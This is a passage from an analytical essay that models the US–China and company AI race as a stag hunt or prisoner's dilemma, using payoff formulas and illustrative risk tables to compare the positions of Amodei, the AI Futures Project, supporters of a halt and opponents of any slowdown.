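| The rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They assign a lower payoff to a mutual race because it makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Better technical methods for controlling AI would not stop a government from misusing it, or a frightened rival from starting a war to prevent defeat. Racing also undermines the safety research that is supposed to make racing acceptable. A test that reveals a dangerous model is of little use if the developer won't stop for fear of falling behind. And if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it.

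They then lower the payoff for racing alone, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Dominating others may require a very large lead, which a rival could prevent by stealing the model or sabotaging the project. An AI that improves itself very quickly might produce such a lead, but it would also be harder to control, and a state that lost control of its AI would gain nothing from winning the race.

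Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint, because states that cooperate can share safety methods and become less likely to fight. The result is a *stag hunt*, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races.

The last change matters most, because without it racing is never worse than holding back, and is better if the rival races, so a cautious state would still race. It is also a strong assumption, since the payoff of 5 is for cooperation that already works, with inspections and penalties. Two states that merely happened not to race would not get all of those benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters. If the final numbers are taken literally, holding back is better when the chance that the rival will also hold back is more than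 one third.

They take no stand on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. They call that certainty unrealistic, partly because racing can provoke a rival that would otherwise have held back. In 2025 they could also argue that no race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing little in frontier models and talent still moved freely between countries. That is harder to argue now that President Trump has declared on social media that whoever wins AI wins. But in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues, who include both authors, judged that China still did not appear determined to race to superintelligence.

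Another way to decide which game the race resembles is to calculate the payoffs from the chance of disaster. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, does this. Winning the race with a safe AI is worth $W$, and losing to a rival's safe AI costs the same amount. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability $P$, both sides get a disaster that costs $D$. If neither side builds, nothing changes. Building while the other side pauses is then worth $(1-P)W - PD$, which is negative when

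$$P > \frac{W}{W+D}$$

The race is a stag hunt when the chance of disaster is above a certain level, and a prisoner's dilemma when it is below. That level is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that AI differs from nuclear weapons because "making it and 'firing' it are the same action". A country that discovers its rival has secretly built a well-controlled superintelligence can't retaliate by starting its own. Ash concluded that a ban could hold only among people who put the chance of doom well above 50%. By the essay's formula, that is true only if the harm from disaster is no greater than the benefit of winning.

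Ash is right about one thing, though. In a stag hunt, the side that holds back while the other builds still does worst of all. With the essay's payoffs, pausing is better than building only if the chance that the rival also pauses is higher than

$$\frac{(1-P)W}{PD}$$

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the chance of disaster is 20%, each side needs to be at least 44% confident that the other will hold back. If the chance of disaster is 50%, 11% confidence is enough. If it is 11%, just above the dividing line, each side needs 90% confidence, which only very good inspections could provide.

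Readers who commented on the essay questioned the payoffs. One thought that winning might be at least as good as disaster is bad, since the winner's values could shape the whole future. A leader who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing might also see winning as a matter of life and death. Both points raise the dividing line. The same reader added that a defeated rival would probably survive and share many of the winner's values, which makes losing less frightening. If winning is better than losing is bad, and the risk of disaster is very low, both sides prefer a race to a joint pause. Holden Karnofsky thinks something like this is already true of some AI companies.

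In a stag hunt, an agreement on joint restraint can hold once each side trusts the other to keep it. But the handover argument concerns a developer that holds back alone, so this doesn't refute it. A developer that is sure its rival will race has the same reason to race in a stag hunt as in a prisoner's dilemma, though in a stag hunt it can gain by persuading its rival to hold back.

### What each side has to assume

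None of the main camps has published values for $R$, $S$ and $T$. The table below gives invented values that fit what each camp has said, with separate figures for a slowdown of a few months and a joint slowdown lasting years. The last column gives the highest chance of losing the lead at which the short slowdown is still better than racing.

| Position | $R$ | $S$, a few months | $S$, years together | $T$ | Value of a rival's success (own = 1) | Highest $q$ |
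|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 20% | 5% | 3% | 40% | 0.5 | 23% |
| AI Futures Project | 60% | 50% | 5% | 70% | 0.5 | 29% |
| Supporters of a halt | 95% | 94% | 10% | 95% | 1 | 100% |
| Opponents of any slowdown | 2% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 0.2 | 1% |

Amodei's position requires that a fairly short slowdown remove most of the risk. In November, he objected to people who treat AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, so in these terms a developer can choose $S$. He also wants to keep $q$ low. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that his September plan limited any slowdown by democracies to what their lead over China allows, and required strict verification of any agreement with Beijing. If a year-long pause would probably lose the American lead, these values support his opposition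 to one.

Amodei's critics mostly dispute $S$. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that AI will go well if everyone does their job. Lifland thinks safety will take far longer than a year or two.

That is why the AI Futures Project is more willing to risk a pause. Suppose that a short pause has a one-in-five chance of leading to a lasting agreement and, if the talks fail, a one-in-five chance of losing the lead. On a scale where complete success is worth 100, the chance of an agreement adds about 10 points to the value of pausing using the AI Futures figures, but only 3 using Amodei's. The two could therefore agree on how China would respond and still disagree about whether to pause first.

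Supporters of a halt, such as the researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who drafted a treaty in 2025, need to assume that almost any superintelligence built soon would be catastrophic. A commenter on the stag-hunt essay proposed a game for this view in which both sides suffer the same enormous loss if either builds. Handing over the lead then does almost no additional harm, because the rival's AI would kill everyone just as surely as one's own. But stopping alone also achieves almost nothing. In the table, a short slowdown lowers the risk by at most one percentage point, while a joint halt lowers it by 85.

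Some opponents of any slowdown think the danger of racing is small. If the risk is 2%, no slowdown can remove more than two percentage points, and even a slight chance of losing to China outweighs that. Others may accept that the danger is serious but think the lead is too small to risk. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. With Amodei's values for everything else, the case against a slowdown requires only a greater than 23% chance that slowing down would lose the lead.

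David Sacks, who used to run AI policy for the Trump administration, said that OpenAI and Anthropic can slow down on their own if they think their models are dangerous, and called giving up some performance for reliability good business, according to ifeng. If he is right, a careful company risks little by slowing down. The argument that restraint hands the lead to less careful developers would then be weak for companies, even if it is strong for countries.

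### Which disagreements matter most?

Between similar American companies, the main question is whether $T$ is higher than $R$. If it isn't, slowing down lowers the risk of catastrophe however likely the company is to lose its lead ($q$). A company that uses the handover argument therefore has to show that its likely successor is more dangerous than the company itself would be while racing. Showing that it is more careful than its successor under normal conditions isn't enough, because racing may eliminate that difference.

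Between the United States and China, more depends on how quickly extra time reduces the risk. The first example, where $R$ was 20%, $T$ was 30% and the limit on $q$ was 60%, assumed that a slowdown cut the risk to 5%. If the same slowdown cuts the risk only to 15%, the limit falls to 33%, and if only to 19%, the limit falls to 9%. No government should risk its lead for a slowdown that its developers can't use. The size of the reduction is also the number with the least evidence behind it, because nobody has yet tried to control a superintelligence.

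$R$ and $T$ tend to rise and fall together, because a powerful AI that is hard to control is dangerous whoever develops it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that control is easy, in which case $R$, $S$ and $T$ are 2%, 1% and 5%. There is a 20% chance that control is hard, in which case they are 70%, 40% and 90%. If nobody knows which case is true and $q$ is the same in both, developers can average the risks, which gives a limit of 52% for $q$. About nine tenths of the benefit of slowing down comes from the hard case, so somebody who thinks AI will probably be easy to control can still have a good reason to slow down.

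If the rival's success is worth only half as much, the limit in the same example drops from 52% to 13%, mostly because the rival would probably succeed in the easy case. So whether to accept a 20% chance of losing the lead depends on how much one values a Chinese success.
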